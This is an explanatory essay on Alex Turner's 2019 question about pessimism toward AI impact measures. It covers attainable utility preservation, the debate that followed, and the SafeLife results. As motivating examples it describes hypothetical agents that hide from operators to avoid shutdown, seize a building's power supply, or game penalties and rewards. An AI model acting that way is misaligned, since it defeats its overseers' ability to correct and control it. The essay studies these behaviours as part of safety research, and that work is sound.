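# Alex Turner's 2019 question on the best reasons for pessimism about impact measures

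## What Turner asked in 2019, and the method under discussion

An impact measure is a formula that scores how large an effect an action has. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, subtract this score from a system's reward as a penalty, hoping the system will do its job without causing large changes that nobody asked for. Some call this approach impact regularisation. In 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). On 10 April 2019, posting as TurnTrout, he asked on LessWrong, a forum that carries a good deal of alignment research, for the best reasons to think that work on impact measures will achieve little.

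### Why penalise impact at all

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and designers often write the wrong rule. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) mention an agent that died on purpose to avoid a video-game level where points were harder to earn, and another that exploited its learned reward predictor by keeping a Pong ball in play indefinitely.

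Side effects are a concern mainly for stronger systems in surroundings richer than a game of Pong. Alignment researchers use "side effect" to mean a change that a system causes while pursuing its goal and that the goal does not mention. Turner and colleagues take the argument for this concern from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. A goal that names only one thing may give no weight to anything else, so an agent that pursues it hard might disrupt the rest of its surroundings whenever that brings even a tiny advantage.

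Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designer supplies a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designer corrects it. This works as long as the agent does no irreversible harm before the correction. If a badly written reward sends a factory robot to the wrong corner of the building, the designer can rewrite it, but a rewrite won't undo the harm if the robot breaks expensive equipment or injures a worker.

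Writing a complete goal for a machine is hard, and writing a complete list of forbidden side effects looks no easier. Impact measures seemed to offer a way to avoid both. People can usually tell a big deal from a small one, and most of what they fear from a misdirected machine is a big deal. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts that followed the question, TurnTrout (2019) starts from this intuition and asks why some things "seem like really big deals to us". If a formula could capture that quality, a designer could write a sloppy goal and still get a tolerable result. The opening post of the series describes the hope for a safeguard that works "without assuming anything about the objective".

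Turner also wanted the measure to be value-agnostic, meaning built without any information about what humans care about. He reasoned that an impact measure is useful when value learning, the attempt to have a system infer what humans want from data about them, has failed. A measure that relied on value learning would fail along with it.

### A grant with a reservation

Turner had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects, so he could spend more time on alignment research. Oliver Habryka, who helped choose the fund's grants, recommended giving him $30,000, and the fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report lists the grant as approved.

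Habryka's grant write-up praised how Turner worked but doubted his research direction. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, started on open sub-problems long before finishing the customary reading, and asked for criticism early. But Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and that a variety of other researchers had told him the same. He would not have recommended the grant, or at least not so large a sum, if other people whose judgement he trusted had not been excited about the work. He worried about drawing attention away from more promising approaches and about bringing "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field.

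He did not say what was wrong with impact measures, which was what Turner wanted to know. Turner asked for the intuitions, experience and facts behind the pessimism, and promised to push back in the comments only to clarify what someone meant. He distinguished between thinking that the problem of measuring impact is intractable and thinking that even a full solution would be of little use.

The doubts about tractability and usefulness call for different evidence. Finding a good formula would settle the first but not the second, because usefulness depends on what the formula is for. The Alignment Forum post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that impact penalties are meant to help keep an AI from catastrophic actions, and that some critics may be faulting them for failing to do something they were never meant to do.

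Turner then gave himself five minutes to write down reasons for pessimism, including some he did not necessarily hold but thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. Five of his six main items concern usefulness. Four of the seven people who answered him began instead with doubts about whether anyone could measure impact in the real world.

### How attainable utility preservation works

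Earlier impact measures were based on the state of the world. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had published in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner started instead from what a change means to somebody, and proposed that impact is "change to our ability to achieve goals". This account of what people mean by the word was later named attainable utility theory. It is separate from the AUP method, which is an attempt to build a penalty on it. Nobody can write down human goals in full, so AUP tracks the agent's own ability to achieve various goals and uses that as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs.

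In Turner and colleagues' version, the designer supplies the task reward R and a finite set of auxiliary goals, R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which is also a reward function. The auxiliary goals need not be related to the task or to human wishes, and in the experiments a program drew them at random. For each auxiliary goal, the agent learns the attainable utility, Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total reward it could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and did its best for goal i from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent keeps track of how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals but does not try to achieve them.

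At every step the agent compares the values for the action it is considering with the values for doing nothing, which the formula writes as ∅. The penalty adds up the differences without regard to sign:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Since goals can come in any units, the raw sum means little. The agent divides it by the total that it could attain by doing nothing, which works as long as the auxiliary rewards are positive:

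$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Finally it multiplies the result by the penalty weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary agent. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how far R may depart from the intended goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the formula and adds a way to adjust λ as the system runs.

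The comparison with doing nothing was developed in response to problems with the obvious alternatives. An agent penalized for any change from the starting state has a motive to stop a clock, because the movement of its hands counts as change. The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent never acted, avoids this problem but creates another. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt saves it, collects the reward and then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken had the robot never acted. The 2019 version of AUP therefore uses a stepwise form of the inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

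The method penalises gains in an agent's attainable utility as well as losses. Penalising gains looks odder, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal, but Turner and colleagues defend it with the case of an agent that expects to be switched off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so hiding from its operators raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise this. Turner had argued in 2018 that the same reasoning covers gathering resources. That argument relied on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. If that claim holds, a grab for power changes the agent's attainable utility for almost every auxiliary goal at once.

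The 2018 version had the same core idea but was more complicated. It used every goal that a computer could evaluate instead of a finite set, gave simpler goals more weight, and defined goals over the agent's stream of actions and observations. It judged each action by its consequences at the end of the agent's whole plan. It also used a budget instead of the later version's λ. Turner expressed the penalty in units of the impact of making one paperclip, and the designer allowed the agent N units. He also proposed an extra check against actions that did not advance the task, because people had already found ways to game the penalty. Turner acknowledged that no real system could consider every computable goal, and the 2019 paper largely presents a version that a computer can run.

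When Turner asked the question, the evidence for AUP came from very small worlds. Turner and colleagues had tested it in five gridworlds, boards on which an agent moves one square at a time for at most 20 steps. Each had a different trap: a crate the agent could push irretrievably into a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, the vase on its belt, or a moving pallet that the agent should leave alone. With λ at 0.67, a version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed with the off-switch and the vase. An AUP agent that learned by trial and error, without a model, also failed with the off-switch, because its one-step comparison missed most of the delayed effect.

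As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which Turner and colleagues took as support for the idea that the ability to achieve one goal goes along with the ability to achieve others. This is some evidence for the idea, but the setting favored that result. Each random goal assigned a value to every state of a tiny board, so closing off any part of the board was likely to affect at least one goal.

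### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show what λ does. An agent has to fetch something from the next room. It has three auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing it could attain 10 on the first, 6 on the second and 4 on the third, so the scale is their sum, 20. The third goal requires an intact vase.

| Route | Task reward | Attainable values afterwards | Scaled penalty | Reward after penalty |
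|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the vase | 0.5 | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take a shortcut and break the vase | 0.7 | 10, 6, 0 | 0.2λ | 0.7 − 0.2λ |
| Seize the building's power supply | 1.0 | 16, 12, 8 | 0.8λ | 1.0 − 0.8λ |

The agent takes the route with the highest number in the last column. It walks round the vase if λ is above 1, breaks the vase if λ is between 0.5 and 1, and seizes the power supply if λ is below 0.5.

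Seizing the power supply leaves the agent better able to achieve all three goals and draws the heaviest penalty in the table. If only losses counted, that penalty would be zero, and the agent would seize the power supply at any λ. Whether the penalty protects the vase depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Without the third goal, breaking the vase would change nothing the agent tracks, so even an enormous λ would not protect it.

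The example also makes λ look easier to set than it was in the experiments. A cautious designer could choose a λ of 5 here and still get the errand done, because the careful route carries no penalty. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues thought that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent did something effective, which is sound advice if the first effective behaviour to appear is also safe.

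### The answers, and a complaint about the exercise

Seven people posted answers: Vaniver, Abram Demski, Daniel Filan, Wei Dai, Victoria Krakovna, Ofer, who quoted a passage by Rohin Shah, and avturchin.

Eli Tyre, who had been recommended for funding in the same grant round, also objected to the exercise itself. Tyre praised the use of five minutes by the clock but called the resulting list "blatantly one-sided", arguing that generating arguments for only one answer biases the search. Tyre proposed spending five minutes on reasons for pessimism and five on reasons for optimism, then going through rounds of counterargument against each list until nothing new turned up, and only then comparing them. Tyre later stopped fully endorsing the comment but still recommended the procedure to anyone who found it interesting. It is good advice for someone making up their mind, but it has less force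 against Turner, who had already published a long case for AUP and needed little prompting to think of reasons for optimism.

Wei Dai wanted Turner or others to push back on the reasons for pessimism, because he was curious which ones would survive. Turner answered that he planned to contest some of them, but that his counterarguments would seem strange and shaky to readers who had not followed the steps behind them. He thought he had made the mistake in 2018 of spending too long on conclusions and too little on the intuitions that led to them.

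Turner was not entirely silent. He asked several of the people who answered pointed questions, and in one long comment he wrote that very few people had understood how AUP worked, which he blamed on his own explanations. He saved his full arguments for his upcoming sequence of posts, *Reframing Impact*, but anyone who wanted to know sooner which concerns he thought were mistaken could message him privately.

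## Can impact be measured without knowing what people value?

Daniel Filan, Victoria Krakovna, avturchin and Wei Dai were the four who began with doubts about measurement. Turner had titled his question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, and their answers to it overlap enough to read as one argument:

1. Any action that matters changes the physical world enormously.
2. A usable impact measure has to ignore most of that change.
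3. Nobody can choose what to ignore without knowing what people value.
4. So researchers might as well work on value learning and do without impact measures.

Filan gave the fullest argument that impact may be impossible to measure without knowing what people value. A computer that does important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and later changes the weather. People wait for a program to finish, or the program reroutes their traffic, so they meet different people and have different children. Filan could not see how a measure could account for such effects unless it described the world much as people do when they judge which worlds are better. He suspected that such a description would need the kind of human input that value learning needs, but he called all this "more of an impression than a belief". Wei Dai thought that impact measures might work in toy models, but that what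 counts as a bad side effect in the real world seemed too complex to capture easily.

The argument's physical claims are hard to dispute. If the argument fails, it is either because an impact measure can ignore irrelevant changes without anyone specifying them, or because specifying them requires much less than value learning.

### Air molecules and hurricanes

The most worrying of Krakovna's three concerns was that irrelevant factors are likely to dominate a value-agnostic measure, because heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules make up most of what changes when anything happens. Her example was AUP with random auxiliary goals. If a program draws goals at random over all the ways the world could be, most of the variation in what those goals reward will come from arrangements of air.

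Like people, an agent that cannot perceive air molecules will treat two rooms that differ only in their air as the same room. But people also fail to perceive some things that matter greatly to them, such as a poisonous gas, so designers may not want an agent whose senses are as limited as ours. Krakovna thought it looked difficult to filter out the irrelevant factors automatically, and that it might be impossible to build a measure that was both useful and truly value-agnostic.

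Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects situations for checking what a proposed measure would make a system do. In one of them, "Chaotic Weather", a system has to cool a data centre. It can do so normally or by bringing on an ice age, which would be more efficient, and both options disturb the molecules of the atmosphere by the same amount. Filan suggests that a measure could distinguish them by using average momentum over a region instead of the momentum of each molecule. This requires some physics and a rough idea of the scale on which people live, but no knowledge of what they want.

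"Chaotic Hurricanes" is a harder case. Almost anything the system does to cool the data centre will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, while the total stays roughly constant. Normal cooling sends a few hurricanes over empty land of little economic value. The system could instead engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes, which would stop them emitting greenhouse gases and so make the data centre easier to cool. Counting hurricanes or displaced air does not distinguish these plans, because they differ in whom the hurricanes hit. A measure has to register that difference, which is good support for the claim that choosing what to ignore takes some knowledge of what people care about.

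It is weaker support for the conclusion that one might as well do value learning, because knowing that inhabited land matters more than empty land is a very small part of knowing what people want. Krakovna made a similar point against her own objection. Being value-agnostic did not seem very important to her in itself, as long as an impact measure was easier to build than a solution to value learning, and she thought at least one existing method plausibly was. With that method, the agent infers what people care about from the state of the world when it arrives. If people have been living in a room and the vase in it is still intact, they have presumably taken care not to break it, and the agent can infer that it should do the same without asking anyone. Designers could also pick auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of the things people care about, and hope that protecting those protects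 the rest.

Under this reply, a measure that borrows some information about human values is less independent of value learning than Turner wanted. How much less depends on what it borrows. A crude list of things that matter could be right even if a system's detailed model of human preferences were badly wrong.

### Butterfly effects

Krakovna's second concern was butterfly effects, the large and practically unpredictable consequences of small actions. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people are later born. If a measure penalises such effects, no action is low-impact. She thought people avoid the problem by counting only effects that are easy to predict and for which they hold someone responsible. A person who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car bears some responsibility, but a person hit by a falling brick does not. If a measure copies this habit and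 exempts butterfly effects, an AI system that can foresee more than we can might deliberately use them to do damage.

She saw two possible solutions. One was to separate butterfly effects from other effects and count them as part of what would have happened anyway. The other was to measure impact with a model of the world too weak to predict butterfly effects, just as people can't predict them. She pointed out that limiting what an agent can model also limits how useful it is.

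AUP's formula somewhat eases this dilemma because attainable utility is an expected value. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its next action will bring a storm to a city or take one away. Both possibilities enter its estimates for acting and for doing nothing, so they largely cancel out. If the agent can tell, and acts to bring the storm, the storm enters only the estimate for acting. So the formula exempts roughly those effects the agent cannot foresee, and therefore cannot use on purpose. This works only if the storm affects some auxiliary goal and the agent uses the same model to plan and to compute its penalty. If it planned with a good model but computed the penalty with a weak one, it would have the loophole Krakovna described.

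The other side of the dilemma gets worse as agents improve, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of its ordinary actions. Chaos limits this to some extent. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that a small initial uncertainty makes certain things impossible for any intelligence to predict reliably, though it may still be possible to predict their statistics. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that people can often control a chaotic system that they cannot predict, for instance by disrupting the warm air from which a hurricane would form. If that is right, chaos limits deliberate interference less than it limits forecasting.

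Filan was most excited about using transparency techniques, which examine how a system reaches its decisions, to find out whether it was deliberately optimising some part of the world its designers did not want it to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. This would distinguish a storm the system aimed to cause from one it caused unintentionally. He admitted that it might first require several philosophical advances on what it means for a thought to refer to something, and a better understanding of what optimisation is.

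avturchin argued from the same kind of effect to a more sweeping conclusion. An AI leaves a vase unbroken, which looks like a low-impact choice. Later a man hits his head on the vase, so leaving it there has turned out to matter a great deal. Then it emerges that the man would have become the next Hitler, and since history is now spared a turn for the worse, leaving the vase alone counts as low-impact again. To find the real impact, avturchin wrote, one would have to follow the consequences "until the end of eternity", and also know human values, so lowering impact is the same task as alignment.

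The example is an objection to scoring an action by its eventual outcome. AUP instead scores an action when the agent chooses it, using what the agent expects at that point, and gives later rewards less weight. If ignorance of the far future ruled out impact measures, it would also rule out value learning, because a system that had learned human values perfectly would still have to act without knowing who was going to trip over the vase. Turner asked what people are doing mentally when they call something low-impact, and avturchin answered that they mean its consequences are very small outside some limits of space and time. This notion is much narrower than the effect on all of history, and a designer might be able to formalise it.

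Krakovna's last concern was that the world is chaotic and never returns to an earlier state, whatever the agent does. Requiring every change to be reversible is therefore hopeless if the measure represents the world in full detail. She thought an agent could still preserve options even if it could not preserve exact states. For example, if one auxiliary goal rewards the presence of vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even though the air around the vase will never be the same again. She expected this concern to disappear once someone found a set of goals that wasn't dominated by irrelevant factors, so resolving it depends on the problem she had put first.

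### Is AUP about the state of the world?

Turner thought that much of this didn't apply to his method. All these objections start from the difference between two states of the world and ask which parts of it should count. He held that impact happens to agents, not to states. If a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach were rotated by 180 degrees, the state of the world would change enormously, but nobody would lose anything. Turner argued that relative reachability would rate this rotation as maximally impactful, because afterwards no state with the old arrangement of stars is reachable. On his own account, ruining the Earth except for what you need to survive is a bigger deal than the rotation.

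Turner asked both Krakovna and Filan whether air molecules would still dominate the measure if the only auxiliary goal were to remain switched on, worth 1 while the agent is running and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that they would not, since her worry was about goals drawn at random. Filan answered that any choice of auxiliary goals amounts to a choice of representation. He said that if the representation differs too much from what people value, either the agent will be unable to do anything important or the penalty will miss harms people care about. Turner asked whether Filan had a central example in mind, and Filan said no.

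An agent whose only auxiliary goal is to remain switched on would be penalized for disabling its off-switch, but not for breaking a vase or anything else that does not affect its chance of being switched off. This goal does avoid penalizing the agent for disturbing air molecules, but only by ignoring nearly everything, including most of what people would call side effects. Turner could reasonably accept that if the aim is only to stop an agent from gaining power, but it does not adequately answer Wei Dai's doubt about side effects in general.

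The discussion then turned to whether AUP is "about state", and Turner complained that people would accept that AUP was different and then slip back into the old way of thinking. He compared AUP to a pocket calculator, which depends on the physical state of the solar system but computes a sum that is not about the solar system. Abram Demski said he kept slipping back because he had thought that if AUP worked, it would surely be because some of the auxiliary goals contained a sensible, human-like picture of the world. Krakovna asked what "about state" meant, and agreed with Filan that if AUP did not penalise effects on the world, "impact measure" was a confusing name for it.

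Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did the most to clarify this. He explained that the AUP penalty does depend on the state of the world, since an agent that has taken over the world is in a very different state and gets a large penalty. The claim is that you can predict the method's main effects without thinking about states, because it discourages gaining power and making irreversible changes no matter how you describe the world. After talking with Turner outside the forum, Shah also noted that many of Turner's claims were about attainable utility theory, which concerns people's real goals, and not about the AUP method, which has to use stand-ins for those goals.

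Turner may be right that people feel impact as a change in what they can achieve, and his thought experiments make a good case for it. But a person's real goals already leave out things like air molecules. Random auxiliary goals may not leave out the right things, and Krakovna and Filan were disputing whether they do.

### The painted wall and the coloured vases

Turner offered a more concrete example to compare AUP with relative reachability. You are in a room and have one chance to let someone paint part of the wall yellow, and you know of no way to remove the paint within any period you care about. You could also ravage everything around you at any time. Suppose that all states count equally. If you do nothing now, every state you can reach later has a clean wall, so allowing the paint cuts you off from all of them. Ravaging your surroundings cuts you off from fewer, because you can still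 reach the states in which they are ravaged. Relative reachability therefore rates the paint as the greater impact. AUP with goals that reward colours in the agent's field of view assigns little impact to the paint, because an agent that prefers blue can look at another part of the room.

Shah agreed that AUP would penalise the paint much less than relative reachability would, because any one goal tends to depend on a few aspects of the world, while relative reachability takes all of them into account. But he thought the two methods were more alike than Turner believed. Relative reachability can get the same benefit if the designer describes the world by a small number of features and leaves out the colour of the wall. He also thought that much of what Turner said about AUP and the pursuit of power would apply to relative reachability if it also penalised gains in reachability.

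Someone still has to choose the features, and Krakovna used the example of a green vase and a blue one to show that AUP faces the same choice. Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what colour it is. The coarsest description that still captures what they care about has one entry for "vase". An auxiliary goal defined over that description rewards either vase equally, and still does if colour is later added to the description. But if the program draws its random goals from the detailed description to begin with, some will reward blue vases more than green ones, and replacing one with the other will count as impact. Krakovna concluded that AUP, and a version of relative reachability that uses sets of states, are both independent of the representation only if the designer starts from the coarsest description that fits the true reward. Finding that description requires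 knowing which differences people care about.

This is the best reply to Turner in the thread. He had a partial answer, because he defined the goals in the real-world version of AUP over the agent's observations rather than over states, which avoids having to decide what the world is made of. But somebody still has to choose the agent's sensors, and that choice affects what it observes. A camera, for example, records colour but misses gas.

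### What happened in SafeLife

Krakovna thought the most informative way to learn whether her concerns were fatal was to test impact measures beyond gridworlds, for instance in Atari games. Researchers ran roughly this kind of test within two years. It used SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had built as a benchmark for work on side effects. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

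SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has, and simple patterns can grow into complicated ones. An agent moves through this world, creating and destroying cells to earn points. Levels also contain fragile green patterns that are worth no points, and the agent can wreck some of them just by coming close. SafeLife has billions of states, while the earlier gridworlds had dozens. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the green cells as they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about four.

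There were too many states for the agent to learn attainable utilities for random goals in a reasonable time, so Turner and colleagues derived an auxiliary goal from the game screen instead. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the screen into a single number and reconstruct the screen from it. That number became the only auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen what it should represent. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how well it could achieve this reward from different positions. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

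The main comparison was with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and given no penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

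AUP's results in the levels where nothing moves by itself are less impressive beside those of a cruder agent, which was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value. That agent earned less reward, but it disturbed fewer green cells than AUP did when removing red cells and in the levels with more green patterns. "Change nothing" is a good rule in such levels. It worked badly once yellow cells appeared at random, where AUP did well but the cruder agent usually wandered about without earning any reward.

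The results varied a good deal with the levels the program generated. In a separate run of tests on the easy levels, AUP with its default settings had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues mostly trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels, though AUP also reduced side effects when every episode used a new level. The gridworld results suggested that adding auxiliary goals would help, but the agent did worse with four or eight, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The agent stopped moving altogether when λ was well above 0.5.

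They also proved a limit on how heavily AUP can penalise a reversible action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can be sure of getting from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. If γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward, the attainable utility of any goal differs between the two states by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

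With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, a change that takes ten steps to undo can shift attainable utility by at most 8.8, out of a possible 33.3. Moving a crate that the agent can move back therefore incurs only a small penalty. But in Krakovna's chaotic world no exact state ever recurs, so the proof doesn't apply, even if the actual penalty is small.

The experiment counts against the claim that someone must tell a measure what to ignore. The network reduced the screen to one number without human advice, and a penalty based on that number protected green patterns nobody had mentioned to the agent. The experiment also counts against the fear that any unpredictability would overwhelm AUP, since it did well in the levels with random events.

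But the game's designers had already left out much of what an impact measure would need to ignore. A SafeLife screen shows a few kinds of coloured cell and has nothing like the air, whose countless arrangements make no difference to anyone. The choice of representation still mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random weighting of the pixels, the penalty did little in three of the four tasks, though it cut side effects by 48% in the levels with random yellow cells. Filan's reply to Turner would lead one to expect this result. The experiment also could not test whether an agent would exploit butterfly effects on purpose, because Krakovna had far-sighted planners in mind and these agents learned by trial and error over a few million steps of a game.

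A commenter later posted the paper under Wei Dai's answer as evidence worth updating on, but called it "a far cry" from avoiding side effects in the real world. In his own post about the result, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner wrote that scaling up AUP took less engineering than he had expected, and that some people had thought it would become impractical. He was still "somewhat pessimistic" about applying such a penalty directly to artificial general intelligence.

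## Would a working impact measure be of use?

Several of the people who answered Turner thought an impact measure would do little for alignment even if somebody wrote a formula that ignored air molecules, counted broken vases and gave seizing power a very high score. Their objections concern what happens when a designer uses the formula.

### Safe, objective and useful at once

Ofer answered by quoting a passage Rohin Shah had written for the Alignment Newsletter a month earlier. Shah wanted an impact measure to be objective (not dependent on human values), to be safe (preventing every catastrophic outcome), and to leave the system able to do something useful. He thought it was hard to have all three, and that people working on impact measures had aimed for objectivity and safety without saying much about usefulness.

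He had made the point in 2018 with a deliberately silly measure, a constant penalty just large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by acting. This met almost every requirement Turner had listed for a good impact measure, because an agent that never does anything is perfectly safe. Shah expected AUP to have a milder form of the same problem. A strict penalty would block most interesting plans, including the catastrophic ones, and relaxing it enough to allow interesting plans would allow catastrophic ones too.

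In the invented example of the vase and the power supply, the agent behaves well at any λ above 1, but only because the careful route carries no penalty. If that route is removed and the shortcut represents useful work, the agent does nothing when λ is above 3.5, takes the shortcut when λ is between 0.5 and 3.5, and seizes the power supply when λ is below 0.5. A designer can still find a good setting in the middle range.

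If the useful job is bigger, with a scaled penalty of 0.6 instead of 0.2, no value of λ makes the agent do it. The agent does nothing if λ is above 1.25 and seizes the power supply if λ is below 1.25. In general, a good λ exists only if the useful plan earns more reward per unit of impact than the catastrophic plan.

Shah suspected that many real tasks fail this test. For example, he tentatively claimed that AUP would either prevent an agent from designing a robot to care for the elderly or allow it to cause a catastrophe while pursuing some other goal. Turner warned him that it is easy to confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it", and thought that an agent people could switch off would have reason to act in ways they approved of. Shah agreed that this would help, but said that the more the method relied on people's approval, the less value-agnostic it would be. He acknowledged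 that he had not proved his claim, which puts the burden on anyone who proposes an impact measure to show that useful plans and catastrophic ones are far enough apart.

### When the goal outbids the penalty

Vaniver likes to split a problem into independent parts, and he doubted that impact was such a part of alignment. Politeness often felt to him like minimising his negative impact, such as when he walked so as not to startle birds, and he expected any solution to alignment to include something similar. But solving impact first did not seem to him to bring the rest of alignment any closer to being solved.

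Turner asked why it wouldn't be enough to get the penalty right. Vaniver answered that if the goal badly overvalues some option, the agent will accept a large, correctly measured penalty to get it. In the example with λ set to 2, seizing the power supply scores −0.6 and the careful route scores 0.5, so the agent walks round the vase. If a mistake in the goal raises the reward for seizing power from 1.0 to 5, the penalty is still correct, but seizing power now scores 3.4 and the agent does it. Only a λ above about 5.6 would prevent this, and a designer who is unaware of the mistake has no reason to set λ that high.

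Turner later assumed that no plan could earn more than 1. Under this cap, seizing power is worse than doing nothing at any λ above 1.25, however badly the designer has overvalued it. But the cap does not guarantee that the agent will choose a useful plan. If the designer divides all the rewards by 5 to fit them under the cap, the shortcut is worth only 0.14 before the penalty. Without the careful route, the agent would again go straight from doing nothing to seizing power as λ fell.

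A more drastic answer is to forbid trade-offs between the goal and the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. Four safety terms, including one for caution and reversibility, take strict priority over a bounded reward for ordinary usefulness, so even an overvalued task cannot outweigh them. This leads to a severe form of Shah's problem. If low impact had this kind of priority in the example, an agent without the careful route would do nothing, because even a small impact would rule out the shortcut.

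Vaniver nevertheless thought the research was worth doing, because exploring different measures would show how the problems of alignment connect. He had already learned from relative reachability how much human judgement must go into a description of the world before a statistical measure over its states means anything. It also suggested to him that designers could give a machine information about values by asking people how different two scenarios are, rather than which is better. He admitted that this did not overcome the main obstacles to value learning.

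### A safety dial or a milder optimiser

Abram Demski disliked that a penalty weight lets its users choose the setting. He compared it to a slider from "safety" to "capability", which somebody must persuade people to leave near the safe end. He would have preferred a theory that identified the best setting, or better still a method in which any departure from alignment clearly made the results worse. Since both might be unachievable, he accepted that impact measures could still be worth having as a backup.

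Demski preferred mild optimisation even as a backup, because an agent with an impact penalty may still optimise very hard. It maximises the task reward minus the penalty, so if the penalty is slightly wrong, it may find a plan that exploits the error. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which the designer blocks one bad plan and the agent takes the closest plan that isn't blocked. Some proposed measures had already failed this way, so Demski would worry about a new one even if he could not find a specific flaw in it.

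He added that a slightly wrong penalty could make a goal worse. For example, the robot that put the vase back on the conveyor belt had a harmless reward and did so only because of the penalty.

Demski's example of mild optimisation was quantilisation. A quantiliser takes the actions that a trusted source, such as a person doing the job, might choose, and ranks them by how well they serve the goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction, say the best tenth, giving more weight to actions the source is more likely to choose.

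The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, illustrates the need with a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the best tenth of a trusted source's actions can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was for that source. If the source is a human trader with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 100,000. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that if designers limit how much more likely any action may become, quantilising is the best way to pursue the goal within that limit.

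Demski conceded that a mild optimiser might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact system would try hard to avoid one. He thought negligence was the easier problem to solve. He also thought that both approaches needed a separate way to get a system to do what people want. He found it hard to be confident in either while researchers were so confused about what human preferences are.

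Later theory gives his preference some support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent maximising a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, some stand-in with very little information can still improve on the present state.

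But mild optimisation depends heavily on the trusted source. In practice a developer would probably train a model to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator lacks the data to rule out actions that a person would never or almost never take, so it gives them a meaningful probability. Limiting how much more likely those actions become then offers little protection.

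A related weakness is that mild optimisation protects much less against mistakes about ordinary actions than against mistakes about unusual ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a calculation with only five possible outputs, whose true reward averages 0.31 before any optimisation. When the scoring rule overrated rare, bad outputs, moderate optimisation raised the true reward to 0.67, but pushing harder brought it down to 0.40. A method with a built-in limit finished at 0.60. When the rule's largest error was on an output that was already common, the limited method failed too, and at one setting the true reward fell to 0.04 while the score was 0.87.

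### Who would use it, and for what

Wei Dai pointed out that AUP aims to avoid only catastrophic side effects, not all bad ones. He argued that people shouldn't use a system made safe only by AUP to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, because it might do serious harm that falls short of catastrophe. They would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where they might reasonably accept lesser harms. He added that alignment researchers often don't say which standard they are aiming for, which can confuse strategists and policymakers.

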